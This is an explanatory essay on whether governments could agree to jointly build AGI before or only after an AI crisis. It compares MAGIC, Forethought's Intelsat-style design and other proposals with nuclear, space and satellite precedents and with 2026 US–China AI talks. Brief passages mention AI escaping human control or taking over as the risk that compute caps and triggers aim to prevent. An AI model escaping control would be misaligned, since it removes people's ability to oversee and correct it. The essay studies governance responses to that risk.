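# Could an international AGI project be agreed before an AI crisis, or only after one?

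## What would an international AGI project be, and when do its proposers expect agreement?

In an international AGI project, several governments would jointly sponsor and oversee the building of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Nobody has started one. Researchers have published designs since 2023, but they disagree about who would belong, whether anyone outside the project could keep building AGI, and what would lead governments to agree.

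AGI means AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work at least as well as skilled people, though definitions vary between proposals. OpenAI's 2018 charter requires only that a system outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The philosopher William MacAskill, who has written one of the most detailed designs for an international project, defines AGI as a system that can do essentially all such work more cheaply than the relevant humans, including experts. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans in almost every field. MacAskill and others think it could follow soon after AGI through an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI ability once AI takes over the work of improving AI.

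An AI crisis is an event that AI causes, or nearly causes, and that is serious enough to change what governments will agree to. That change won't necessarily make them more willing to build AGI together. People call a crisis a warning shot if its harm is limited and it shows that worse could follow.

"Agreement" can also mean a drafted design, a signed treaty or an operating project. Anyone can draft a design, but a treaty needs governments to sign it, and an operating project needs chips, buildings, staff and money, which may arrive years after the signatures or never. Governments could sign before anything has gone badly wrong, after harm has occurred, or at a capability trigger, a level of AI ability that they have named in advance and that obliges them to act whether or not anyone has been harmed. They could also combine these, for example by signing a treaty in calm conditions that starts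 the project only when a trigger is reached.

Joint development also differs from several agreements that people discuss alongside it. Under an inspection regime, each country keeps building its own AI while outsiders check that it follows the rules. An incident hotline lets governments warn each other but doesn't restrict development. A halt treaty stops development beyond some limit and creates no shared laboratory to continue it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes such a halt as a global moratorium, which would begin once the world could monitor and restrict dangerous AI activity. A slowdown doesn't require a joint project either. In Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues' *AI 2040*, humanity delays superintelligence until 2040 while dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders.

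A joint project that is meant to be a monopoly includes most of these lesser agreements. Its members have to halt everyone else's work and check that others comply with the halt (verification). They also have to agree on who controls the project, who pays for it, and where the machines are located. That is much more to negotiate, but one argument for a joint project is that a share in it gives countries a reason to accept the halt.

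### The designs of 2023

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) compares four kinds of institution that states might create. The team included researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and several universities. A Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific consensus, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does, and an Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards and possibly monitor compliance. Only the other two would do joint technical work. In an AI Safety Project, leading researchers would study how to make AI reliable, using models obtained from AI companies. A Frontier AI Collaborative would acquire or develop advanced systems and spread access to them.

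Only the Collaborative might build frontier AI, and Ho and colleagues marked that task "Maybe" in their table of functions. They worried that a body set up to share powerful general-purpose systems would also spread the dangerous uses. It might have to exclude some states, or admit only those that had already accepted limits on their own AI. Access to the Collaborative's technology could then be the reward for accepting those limits, they suggested. They wrote that some challenges may require international action before the risks materialise, but they were vague about when. They treated arms-control-style agreements on AI as a more distant matter and named no event that would prompt them.

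Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) went much further in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would outlaw all other training runs above a set amount of computing power and require cloud-computing companies to block them. Later, they would track specialised chips through a directory and withhold them from countries that stayed out. MAGIC would lower the threshold as better algorithms reduced the computing power needed to train dangerous systems. Its researchers would undergo strict background checks and work isolated from the internet, and the benefits would go to all signatories.

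The authors want agreement before a crisis, since they call for an immediate restriction on development outside the consortium. Their plan begins with the hardest step, national moratoriums in the United States and a few other countries, followed by a treaty and then the consortium. They say they do not address whether a moratorium is politically feasible.

One objection to MAGIC comes from supporters of a cap on computing power. They want a cap because nobody knows how to build AGI safely, and an AI that escapes human control would be just as dangerous if it were built under a treaty. Choosing the threshold adds to the problem. If it is low enough to be certainly safe, states will want to exceed it for their own projects. If it is any higher, MAGIC cannot safely exceed it either. A ban without exceptions is also easier to defend in public than one that exempts MAGIC.

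Hausenloy and colleagues give no direct answer, but they do describe safeguards. MAGIC would first try to build provably safe systems no more capable than existing ones. If that succeeded, it would slowly expand their abilities. If it failed, it would stop building and wait for new evidence. How much this helps depends on whether safety can be proved at all, and they admit that they lack substantial empirical evidence for safer architectures. Without a proof, MAGIC would in effect be a treaty to halt development, plus a research laboratory.

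Miotti, one of the three, has since emphasized the ban. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) paired MAGIC with a global cap on computing power. In September 2026, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments to prohibit superintelligence now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

### Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill works at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. His design, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), is named after Intelsat, the body that built the first global satellite communications network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) had already argued for that model over the more usual ones, the Manhattan Project and the physics laboratory CERN, on the grounds that people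 will probably use AGI mainly for commerce.

The project would have nine founding members. Five are the "Five Eyes" countries, which already share intelligence: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, hold essential parts of the semiconductor supply chain. MacAskill excludes Taiwan from the founding group to improve the chance that China will join later, and China because he presumes the United States would refuse it as a founder. Both could buy in afterwards. He concedes that the group doesn't represent the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get any meaningful international control.

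Members would invest in the project and hold equity in it, and votes would follow equity.

| Holder | Equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Not clear |
| Other countries, companies and individuals, who buy in stages | 23% | Countries only |

Half of the 10% would go to countries in equal portions and half in proportion to population. To be in good standing, a non-member country could not train its own frontier models or attack members. In return, it would get cheap, restricted access to the project's AI, trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Members would shut all other countries out of AI-related trade.

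The ban on frontier training runs outside the project (computations that produce models at or beyond the best existing level) also applies to the project's members. The draft treaty sets the threshold at 10^27 computing operations. Above it, a member would need the project's approval and would have to let overseers verify that the new model was not becoming able to meaningfully automate AI research. The project could change the threshold as algorithms improved. It would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build the AGI.

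Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These decisions include deploying a model, releasing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and setting the values it should follow.

To deploy a new model, the United States would need the support of two-thirds of the nine founders, or six including itself. It would therefore have to win over at least five of the other eight, and any four of them could block it. Five might not be enough, because the decision also needs 66.7% of the vote, and MacAskill does not settle how to count the votes. If every share counted, the United States and five founders with equal holdings would have 52 + (5 × 1.875), or about 61.4%, and all nine founders together would have only 67%. But companies' shares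 carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23% and those shares were left out of the count, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, and would meet this vote-share requirement on its own.

In that case, only the founders' test would prevent the United States from having full control. MacAskill includes the test in his table of proposals but omits it from the draft treaty in his appendix, which requires only two-thirds of vote share. Governments that negotiated from the appendix would want to restore it. The United States could block any major decision, because the rest of the world could never hold more than 48% of the votes.

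MacAskill proposes physical and cryptographic safeguards in addition to voting. Half the project's data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches. The project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could unlock them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. He suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, a standard cryptographic method. If six founders must agree, the secret key is one point on a curve (a polynomial of degree five) and each founder holds a different point. Any six founders can combine their points to work out the curve and find the key, but five would learn nothing about the key.

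Both devices are meant to stop the United States from seizing the data centres once AGI exists. MacAskill proposes dividing the weights only "if technically feasible", and this would mainly protect a model in storage, since a model in use has to be unlocked somewhere. On the kill switches, he grants in a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the same note, that the United States plausibly "wouldn't stand for this". In his milder variant, each founder could destroy only its own fraction of the chips.

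### When MacAskill expects agreement

MacAskill wants the project to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, so that it leads by enough to slow down at dangerous moments. He says that ideally this "starts fairly soon", because on current trends the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Governments may find it politically hard to put that much into a single project, let alone ten times as much.

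He only tentatively thinks that a project is feasible and desirable. He is more confident that it is worth having a good design ready "in case some event triggers a sudden and large change in political sentiment", and this is his reason for doing the work now. He doesn't say what the event would be, but a disaster or a startling demonstration of what AI can do would fit the description.

MacAskill argues that the prospects for a project depend on what American leaders believe about AI. In one scenario, they think AI will matter about as much as electricity or the internet, and a project has to attract them mainly by sharing costs. In the other, they take an intelligence explosion seriously and would give up far more to manage it. Allies' threats, such as refusing to supply the Dutch lithography machines that chipmakers depend on, would also be more credible. MacAskill thinks a project is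 more likely in the second scenario but that the first scenario is itself more likely, which implies that current politics are unfavorable to his plan. He proposes persuading leaders that an intelligence explosion may be near, which would require neither a formal trigger nor any harm.

A short timeline to AGI can also be a reason not to found a new institution. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* presents an alternative in which investors from around the world could own part of an AGI venture that operates under a government's rules. It lists practicality, especially if AGI is close, among the advantages of this model over those based on the Manhattan Project, CERN or Intelsat.

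MacAskill has become less enthusiastic since he first wrote the note. He now gives more weight to the possibilities that the intelligence explosion will be milder and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to solve alignment (the problem of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend). Either would weaken the case for a monopoly. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), Forethought's collection of this work, describes most of it as part of a line of research that Forethought does not currently plan to pursue further.

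### A convention at a capability trigger

In a separate note of January 2026, *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*, MacAskill proposes deciding in advance what would trigger negotiations. Experts would define a threshold for the start of an intelligence explosion, with technical benchmarks, investment figures and economic indicators as guidelines. The United States would commit beforehand to pause frontier development for one month once a panel ruled that AI had crossed the threshold, and to convene other countries. Any country that also verifiably paused and refrained from aggression, such as stealing model weights, could send delegates. They would spend the month drafting treaties on subjects including AI development, new weapons, space resources, the protection of democracy and the rights of digital minds.

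Forethought argues that the threshold should come before AI poses a serious risk of taking over, and while other countries can still put pressure on the leading country. It should also come late enough for politicians to see that an intelligence explosion may be close, and for AI to help with the deliberation. A threshold would give leaders a date to start acting, which a gradual process otherwise lacks.

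None of this creates a joint project directly. MacAskill raises joint development only in reply to the objection that the United States would soon be too powerful for any treaty to bind it. He suggests the delegates could agree that all further development should go through an international collaboration. Under this plan, governments would agree to a joint project in the weeks after a trigger, if at all.

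He concedes several weaknesses. A month's pause would use up too much of the leader's advantage if the lead is only a few months, and it would come too late if the explosion takes days or weeks. He thinks the most compelling alternative is to regulate these matters as soon as possible instead of leaving them to a convention. The panel could also declare an explosion that isn't happening, or wait for one while slower dangers build up. Washington would still have to make its promise in calm conditions, before the threshold, when the danger looked remote, and keep it when racing ahead offered the most. The best argument for the plan is that this promise is much smaller than a treaty to build AGI together.

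### Designs that stop short of joint development

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes keeping AI development in private hands. The United States and its democratic allies would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keeping high-risk systems away from states that refuse the rules. Their leverage is the chip supply chain, since they contribute more than 90% of its value. A central organisation would issue standards and send inspectors, and member governments would write the standards into their own law. A state that broke the standards could be expelled and lose access to advanced chips.

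O'Keefe allows that states may one day trust an international body to regulate their AI industries directly, but thinks this "currently seems out of reach" because governments will guard their sovereignty over those industries. He names no crisis that would make it possible, though he does describe other developments that would force changes to Chips for Peace. If China built an independent chip industry, the allies would have less leverage and might have to admit China. If governments began to build frontier AI themselves for national security, a system that relies on each state to police its own companies would work less well. This second possibility weakens the hope that Chips for Peace could grow into a joint project, because governments that become more involved in AI might do so as rivals.

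The United Nations' High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of experts serving in a personal capacity, recommended seven modest measures in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), including a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. It declined to recommend an international AI agency, finding that nobody had yet made the case for a body with powers of verification and enforcement and that member states had little appetite for an expensive new organisation.

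The Advisory Body did say that states might need a stronger institution if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. It also said that a global mechanism to enforce "red lines" might include commitments to pool resources for AI research, as countries do at CERN. It came no closer than this to proposing joint development, and it noted that AI calls for a more distributed approach than particle physics does. It listed possible thresholds for creating a stronger institution: the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain, the deployment of systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state, and signs of superintelligence. These resemble capability triggers, but they oblige no one to act, and member states would decide whether to begin.

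The Advisory Body observed that the modern international system came out of the world wars, and that increasingly powerful weapons led to the regimes that limit them, which suggests that strong institutions follow danger. But it also warned that AI is so fast, autonomous and opaque that waiting for a threat to emerge may make the response too late. In the meantime, it proposed that experts monitor the risks.

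## What does history show about agreements made before and after crises?

History gives some support to the idea that strong institutions form after dangerous events, but less than supporters of a joint AGI project might hope. After a scare, governments have mostly agreed to limit something or to communicate faster. The joint enterprises they have built grew out of shared scientific interests, commerce or competition with a rival. Ten cases can't establish a rule, and some are hard to classify.

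| Case | Recent shock | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Proposal for joint control, which failed |
| CERN, 1953 | None | Joint laboratory |
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | None | Limits |
| US–Soviet hotline, 1963 | Cuban missile crisis | Communication |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Cuban missile crisis | Limits |
| Intelsat, 1964 | First human spaceflight, by the Soviet Union | Joint commercial network |
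| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | None immediately before | Limits |
| Nuclear accident conventions, 1986 | Chernobyl | Communication and assistance |
| International Space Station, 1998 | Collapse of the Soviet Union | Joint station |
| ITER, 2006 | None | Joint fusion reactor |

### The Baruch Plan

The closest precedent for a project like MAGIC is the American proposal of June 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. The United States made it ten months after destroying Hiroshima and Nagasaki with atomic bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, argue that such radical schemes won official backing because the bomb was so spectacular and because people who had just lived through a world war thought ordinary politics had failed.

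A committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, a senior public official, produced the original version in March 1946, with the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer among its advisers. The committee thought that inspection alone could not stop countries from diverting material to bombs, so it proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own the world's uranium mines and refineries and have a monopoly on all dangerous work. This would make inspection easier, because any uranium mine in national hands would be a violation, whatever its purpose. The Authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that no country would gain a large advantage if the arrangement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil. MacAskill's proposal to put half of an AGI project's data centres outside the United States has a similar purpose.

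President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress found acceptable, to present the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch made the plan harsher by adding swift and certain punishment for violators, which no country could veto in the Security Council. He also left mining and refining to private industry. He wanted a survey of Soviet resources to come first and the United States to give up its bombs only at the end. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, objected that the United States was asking the Soviet Union to give up its only two bargaining advantages, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium and thorium deposits, before deciding whether to go ahead with the deal.

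The dispute over the veto took up much of the negotiation, though Acheson and other critics thought it hardly mattered. If a great power broke the treaty, the only serious sanction would be war, and a veto wouldn't prevent other countries from waging one.

Five days after Baruch, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite sequence. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect, though only the United States had any bombs. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies, according to the documents in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, but they would be within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union held a veto.

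The commission adopted a report containing Baruch's principles on 30 December 1946, less than 17 months after Hiroshima. Ten members voted for it, none voted against, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, according to a New York Herald Tribune report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. Support was weaker than the vote suggests. Time's *The Inflexibles* describes British, Canadian and Dutch displeasure at American inflexibility that month, and only Australia and Brazil still backed Baruch's demand for an immediate showdown. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from taking effect. Talks continued until November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

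Some accounts of the Baruch Plan's failure emphasise its terms. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, criticises American negotiators for relying too heavily on a technical plan and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union required. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI, reports Boudreaux and colleagues' conclusion that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance.

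But Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, before anyone had offered him terms. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman wouldn't either. Better terms might have made it more embarrassing for Stalin to refuse, but he might still have refused.

Verification was another obstacle. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have revealed the locations of Soviet facilities, making it easier for the United States to attack them. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine a scheme that would have satisfied one side without threatening the other. They think any one of several causes would have been enough to make the plan fail, and that some of these were American. Many officials in Washington expected to keep their monopoly for years, and by mid-1946 the administration was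 negotiating only for propaganda.

I find their explanation more persuasive than any single cause.

 

Hiroshima persuaded American officials to propose international control, but it also led the Soviet Union to speed up its bomb project and Britain to restart its own. A crisis that showed what AGI could do might likewise prompt both proposals for international control and faster national projects, especially if one country controlled the system.

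MacAskill hopes to have a design ready when political sentiment changes. With nuclear weapons, nobody had a detailed plan for international control until seven months after Hiroshima, although the physicist Niels Bohr had urged Churchill and Roosevelt to consider it in 1944. By then news of a Soviet spy ring had broken, the Soviet Union had missed a deadline to withdraw its troops from Iran, and Churchill had given his "Iron Curtain" speech. An earlier plan would have come when relations with the Soviet Union were better. But Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better policymaking would have been enough. They think success would have required a change as large as Stalin dying in 1945 or the two sides having equal military strength.

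### After the Cuban missile crisis

The United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over missiles in Cuba in October 1962. Within a year they had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests, but both ideas were older than the crisis.

Miller (2020) notes in *Nuclear Hotlines* that someone suggested a direct US–Soviet link in 1958, without success. According to the official history published with the 1963 hotline memorandum, both governments proposed better communication between leaders in the spring and summer of 1962, but as part of sweeping disarmament plans, and the Soviet Union would not separate it from the rest. During the Cuban missile crisis that October, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev sometimes took many hours to arrive. That December the United States offered the link as a standalone measure. The Soviet Union accepted in April 1963, and the two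 governments signed the memorandum in June.

The hotline was inexpensive and didn't require either side to give up any weapons. But it didn't guarantee calm. During the 1967 Arab–Israeli war, the Soviet premier used it to threaten military action.

Negotiators had got much further on a test ban. In 1958 an international conference of experts studied for two months how to detect violations, and concluded that a network of monitoring stations could verify a complete ban. Talks began that autumn, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing for nearly three years. The talks then stalled over inspections, which Moscow regarded as spying. In September 1961 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suggested banning only tests in the atmosphere, which other countries could detect without inspectors, but Moscow refused. On 27 August 1962 American and British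 delegates proposed a draft ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater, and the Soviet delegate rejected it the same day, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Russia Rejects Western Test Ban Proposals*.

Eleven months later, the Soviet Union accepted that draft with two exceptions, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The United States dropped a clause allowing peaceful explosions, and in return the Soviet Union accepted a withdrawal clause. The final talks took ten days.

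The Cuban missile crisis contributed to the limited nuclear test ban, since Kennedy and Khrushchev wrote to each other about arms control as the crisis ended. But Khrushchev took another eight months to accept a limited ban, and both governments faced public anger about radioactive fallout. The crisis did not settle the argument over inspections. In December 1962 Khrushchev offered to allow two or three a year, but he withdrew the offer the following July.

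The Limited Test Ban Treaty moved testing underground without stopping the arms race. Kennedy won his military chiefs' support by promising an aggressive programme of underground tests. Kimball and Boese add in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40* that by ending the most visible part of the arms race, the treaty weakened public pressure for a complete ban, which negotiators did not finish until 1996. A modest AI agreement after a crisis could likewise weaken the political pressure that a joint project would need.

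### After Chernobyl

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. On 21 May the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) decided to have government experts draft two conventions, one on notifying other countries of an accident and one on helping affected countries respond. Experts from 62 countries produced the drafts within five weeks, by mid-August. States adopted both in September, and the notification convention took effect on 27 October, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

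The experts built on guidelines that the IAEA had issued on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985. Chernobyl gave governments a reason to turn this voluntary guidance into obligations.

The conventions, like the 2026 US–China channel for AI incidents, concern what governments do after something has gone wrong. They set no rules for building or running reactors. A convention on the safety of nuclear power plants followed only in 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing each other's reports.

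### Limits without a disaster

Twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959. It grew out of scientific cooperation during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58. The treaty bans military bases and nuclear explosions in Antarctica, sets aside disputes over territory, and lets the parties inspect each other's stations. The Soviet Union resisted inspections at home but accepted them in Antarctica, where it had little to hide.

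The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons from orbit. In September 1962, a month before the Cuban missile crisis, an American official announced that the United States intended to keep the arms race out of space. The United States and the Soviet Union had outlines of an agreement by the end of 1963. The crisis may have helped, but the treaty came more than four years after it.

In both treaties, governments gave up things they did not yet depend on. That is easier before a technology becomes valuable. Frontier AI is probably past that point, given how much companies already invest in it.

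### Joint projects

Twelve countries signed the convention for CERN, the European physics laboratory, in 1953, without needing a disaster to prompt them. European physicists had fallen behind the United States, and the accelerators they wanted were too expensive for most countries to build alone. The convention keeps CERN out of military work and requires it to make its results public. That second rule would be dangerous for a laboratory building AGI.

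ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, is a joint project between rivals. Its members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. The project has been very slow. Mikhail Gorbachev proposed it to Ronald Reagan in 1985, the members signed the founding agreement in 2006, and they are still building it. Sharing the research was easier because commercial fusion power seemed decades away.

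Russia joined the International Space Station project only after the Soviet Union had collapsed and the rivalry with the United States had ended, whereas Reagan had invited American allies to take part in 1984. The United States brought Russia in partly to keep Russian rocket engineers from selling their skills abroad. The partners signed the present agreement in 1998. China has never been a partner.

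Intelsat is the most encouraging case for a joint AGI project, because communications satellites were profitable and strategically important. Two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space in April 1961, Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. In May he announced plans for a Moon landing and a global satellite system. The shock was a rival's success, which hurt nobody. The idea existed before the shock in this case too, as a 1960 staff report for Lyndon Johnson had called for a global system. The government also wanted to stop the telephone company AT&T from building a private monopoly that would neglect poorer countries.

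Congress passed the Communications Satellite Act in August 1962, creating a company called COMSAT to work with other countries. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries signed interim agreements for a shared satellite network. Members had votes in proportion to their expected use of it, which gave the United States 60.1%. For important decisions, the United States needed another 12.5% from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European member had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days, so Europe could only delay them.

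The network reached every continent by 1969. The members then renegotiated, and under the terms that took effect in 1973 the United States could hold no more than 40% of the votes. COMSAT also lost its role as manager.

Forethought attributes the speed of the first agreement partly to the small number of negotiators and partly to the promise to renegotiate the terms later. The Europeans expected the American technological lead to shrink, which would strengthen their position when they renegotiated. Allies in an AGI project might instead expect the leading country to pull further ahead once it has AGI. If it did, their leverage would be greatest at the start, and a promise to renegotiate would be worth much less.

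Intelsat was also a way of competing with the Soviet Union, which launched a small network of its own in 1971. A Chinese lead in AI could similarly push the United States towards its allies, and two blocs would then race each other. With satellites, armed forces could keep their own systems for classified messages while sharing the civilian network. Separating military from civilian AGI would be much harder, because the same model could write commercial software and attack an enemy's computers.

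### How AGI differs

In the 1940s governments controlled and paid for nuclear technology, and in the 1960s the American government owned every rocket that could launch an American satellite. But today private companies develop frontier AI and own most of the chips. To bring its AI industry into a joint project, a government would first have to buy, commandeer or regulate those companies. AT&T's defeat shows that the American government can overrule a leading firm, but AT&T needed government rockets and had no global satellite business to lose.

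The commercial value of AI could make an agreement harder or easier to reach. It makes halting development outside the project more costly than halting atomic work was in 1946, when nobody knew what nuclear power would be worth. It also gives the project's members more to share, and Forethought suggests that allies might therefore accept terms that favour the United States.

Even the quickest precedents were slow compared with AI development. The Chernobyl conventions took five months and the hotline eight, although negotiators had earlier proposals to work from and little to build. The interim Intelsat agreement came two years after the American law, even though the countries involved were friendly. AI companies can release several new models in that time.

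It is harder to judge how easily AI development could be hidden. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) contrasts atomic bombs, which are expensive and difficult to hide, with AI weapons, which may be neither. The contrast is weaker for frontier training runs, which need large and costly data centres. Outsiders can find these data centres more easily than they can tell what the chips inside are computing, whereas a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere is easy to detect. Hatz reports researcher Mauricio Baker's argument that verification for AI could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons, if governments focus on chips and develop the methods in advance.

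Additional nuclear weapons also add much less value once a country has enough to retaliate after any attack. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop bringing an advantage. In Hatz's account, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. They consider a similar agreement on AI unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look like.

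## Do the positions of the United States, China and Europe leave room for a project now?

In late 2026 the American and Chinese governments are talking to each other about AI, but neither has publicly proposed building AGI with the other. The United States wants to stay ahead, and China wants a larger part in setting the rules. Europeans have shown more interest in a shared laboratory, but the money they have committed would not pay for one that could build AGI.

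### The United States

The best-known American forecast of a government AGI project describes a national project. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Companies would still do much of the work, perhaps as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do for the Pentagon.

Aschenbrenner thought no government would leave superintelligence to a start-up, because it could decide a war. He also doubted that companies could stop Chinese spies from stealing model weights and research secrets. If AI began to improve itself rapidly, someone would have to make dangerous decisions quickly, and he preferred a military chain of command to a chief executive. He expected officials to become frightened as they watched the systems improve, even without a disaster.

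He did leave room for allies. His model was the Quebec Agreement of 1943, under which Britain joined the American atomic bomb project. Britain would contribute Google DeepMind, and Japan and South Korea would contribute their place in the chip supply chain. But the precedent is discouraging for junior partners, because in 1946, a year after the bomb worked, Congress passed a law that cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets. MacAskill's proposals for divided model weights and kill switches are meant to prevent a similar exclusion.

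In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to beat China to AGI. Under its plan, Congress would give the executive branch money and authority for multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Secretary of Defense would give the project's supplies the highest priority rating. Such a programme could later admit allies, but it would make a joint project with China harder to start.

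The Trump administration has not gone that far in public. Its Genesis Mission, which the president ordered in November 2025, directs the Department of Energy to build a shared AI platform for scientific research. The order compares the mission's urgency to the Manhattan Project's, but the aim is faster science, not AGI.

Abroad, the administration turned away from international AI governance in 2025. In February it declined to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration, and Vice President JD Vance warned at the summit against excessive regulation. Its AI Action Plan, published in July, called for exporting American AI to allies and countering Chinese influence in international bodies. In September Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. He repeated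 this at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

This seems to rule out anything like MAGIC. It doesn't rule out every agreement, since the administration objects more to institutions with authority over the United States than to deals it negotiates itself. The same week Kratsios spoke, Trump proposed an international effort to use AI to verify the ban on biological weapons. MacAskill's design, with its American majority, fits this attitude better than a UN body would. But under the export policy, allies are customers, and the administration would have to decide it wanted them as part-owners.

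### China

On 26 July 2025, three days after the American plan appeared, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai. China offered to host the headquarters there. The organisation would help countries match AI suppliers with users, train people in developing countries, and coordinate national strategies, rules and technical standards.

These aims do not include building AGI together. The proposal is closer to the standards body, and to the part of Ho and colleagues' Frontier AI Collaborative that would share access to AI, than to the part that might develop frontier systems. It would also give China a forum of its own design, in which many members would want cheap access to AI more than limits on it.

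China prefers to give the United Nations the central role. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said so again on 28 September 2026 while welcoming talks with Washington (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026). So the two governments disagree about where negotiations should happen as well as what they should cover. Bilateral talks avoid the disagreement about venue, but only for matters the two governments can settle alone.

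### The 2026 summits

An earlier attempt at such talks failed. In Geneva in 2024, the Biden administration sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Carnegie's analysis argues against any deal that trades chips for Chinese safety commitments. If American negotiators accept that advice, they will have to offer China something else.

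Trump and Xi restarted the process in Beijing in May 2026 by agreeing to launch a dialogue between their governments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said then that the United States could hold talks because it was "in the lead" (CNBC, *U.S. can hold AI talks with China*, 2026). By that logic, a shrinking lead would make Washington less willing to talk. It might also make Washington keener on an agreement that slowed both sides, but in September Trump was resisting calls to slow down, arguing that it would help China catch up (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026).

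When Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, he proposed a system for the United States and China to notify each other of AI incidents. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Leaving them out made it easier to agree on something small, but it also excluded what China had wanted most in Geneva.

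Xi then visited Washington, and the two governments announced that they would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange by November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American text, which refers to "super intelligence", and the Chinese text, which refers to AI. Trump prefers the new term for AI in general, so an American statement that uses it is not evidence that the leaders discussed machines far more capable than people.

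Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which incidents would justify using the AI channel or what each side would tell the other. By contrast, the memorandum that set up the 1963 hotline had an annex specifying the telegraph route. Nearly two months after the Washington summit, the public still didn't know who would staff the AI channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026). The article summarises the argument of Christopher LaRoche, who worried that without shared criteria one government might mistake a technical failure for an attack.

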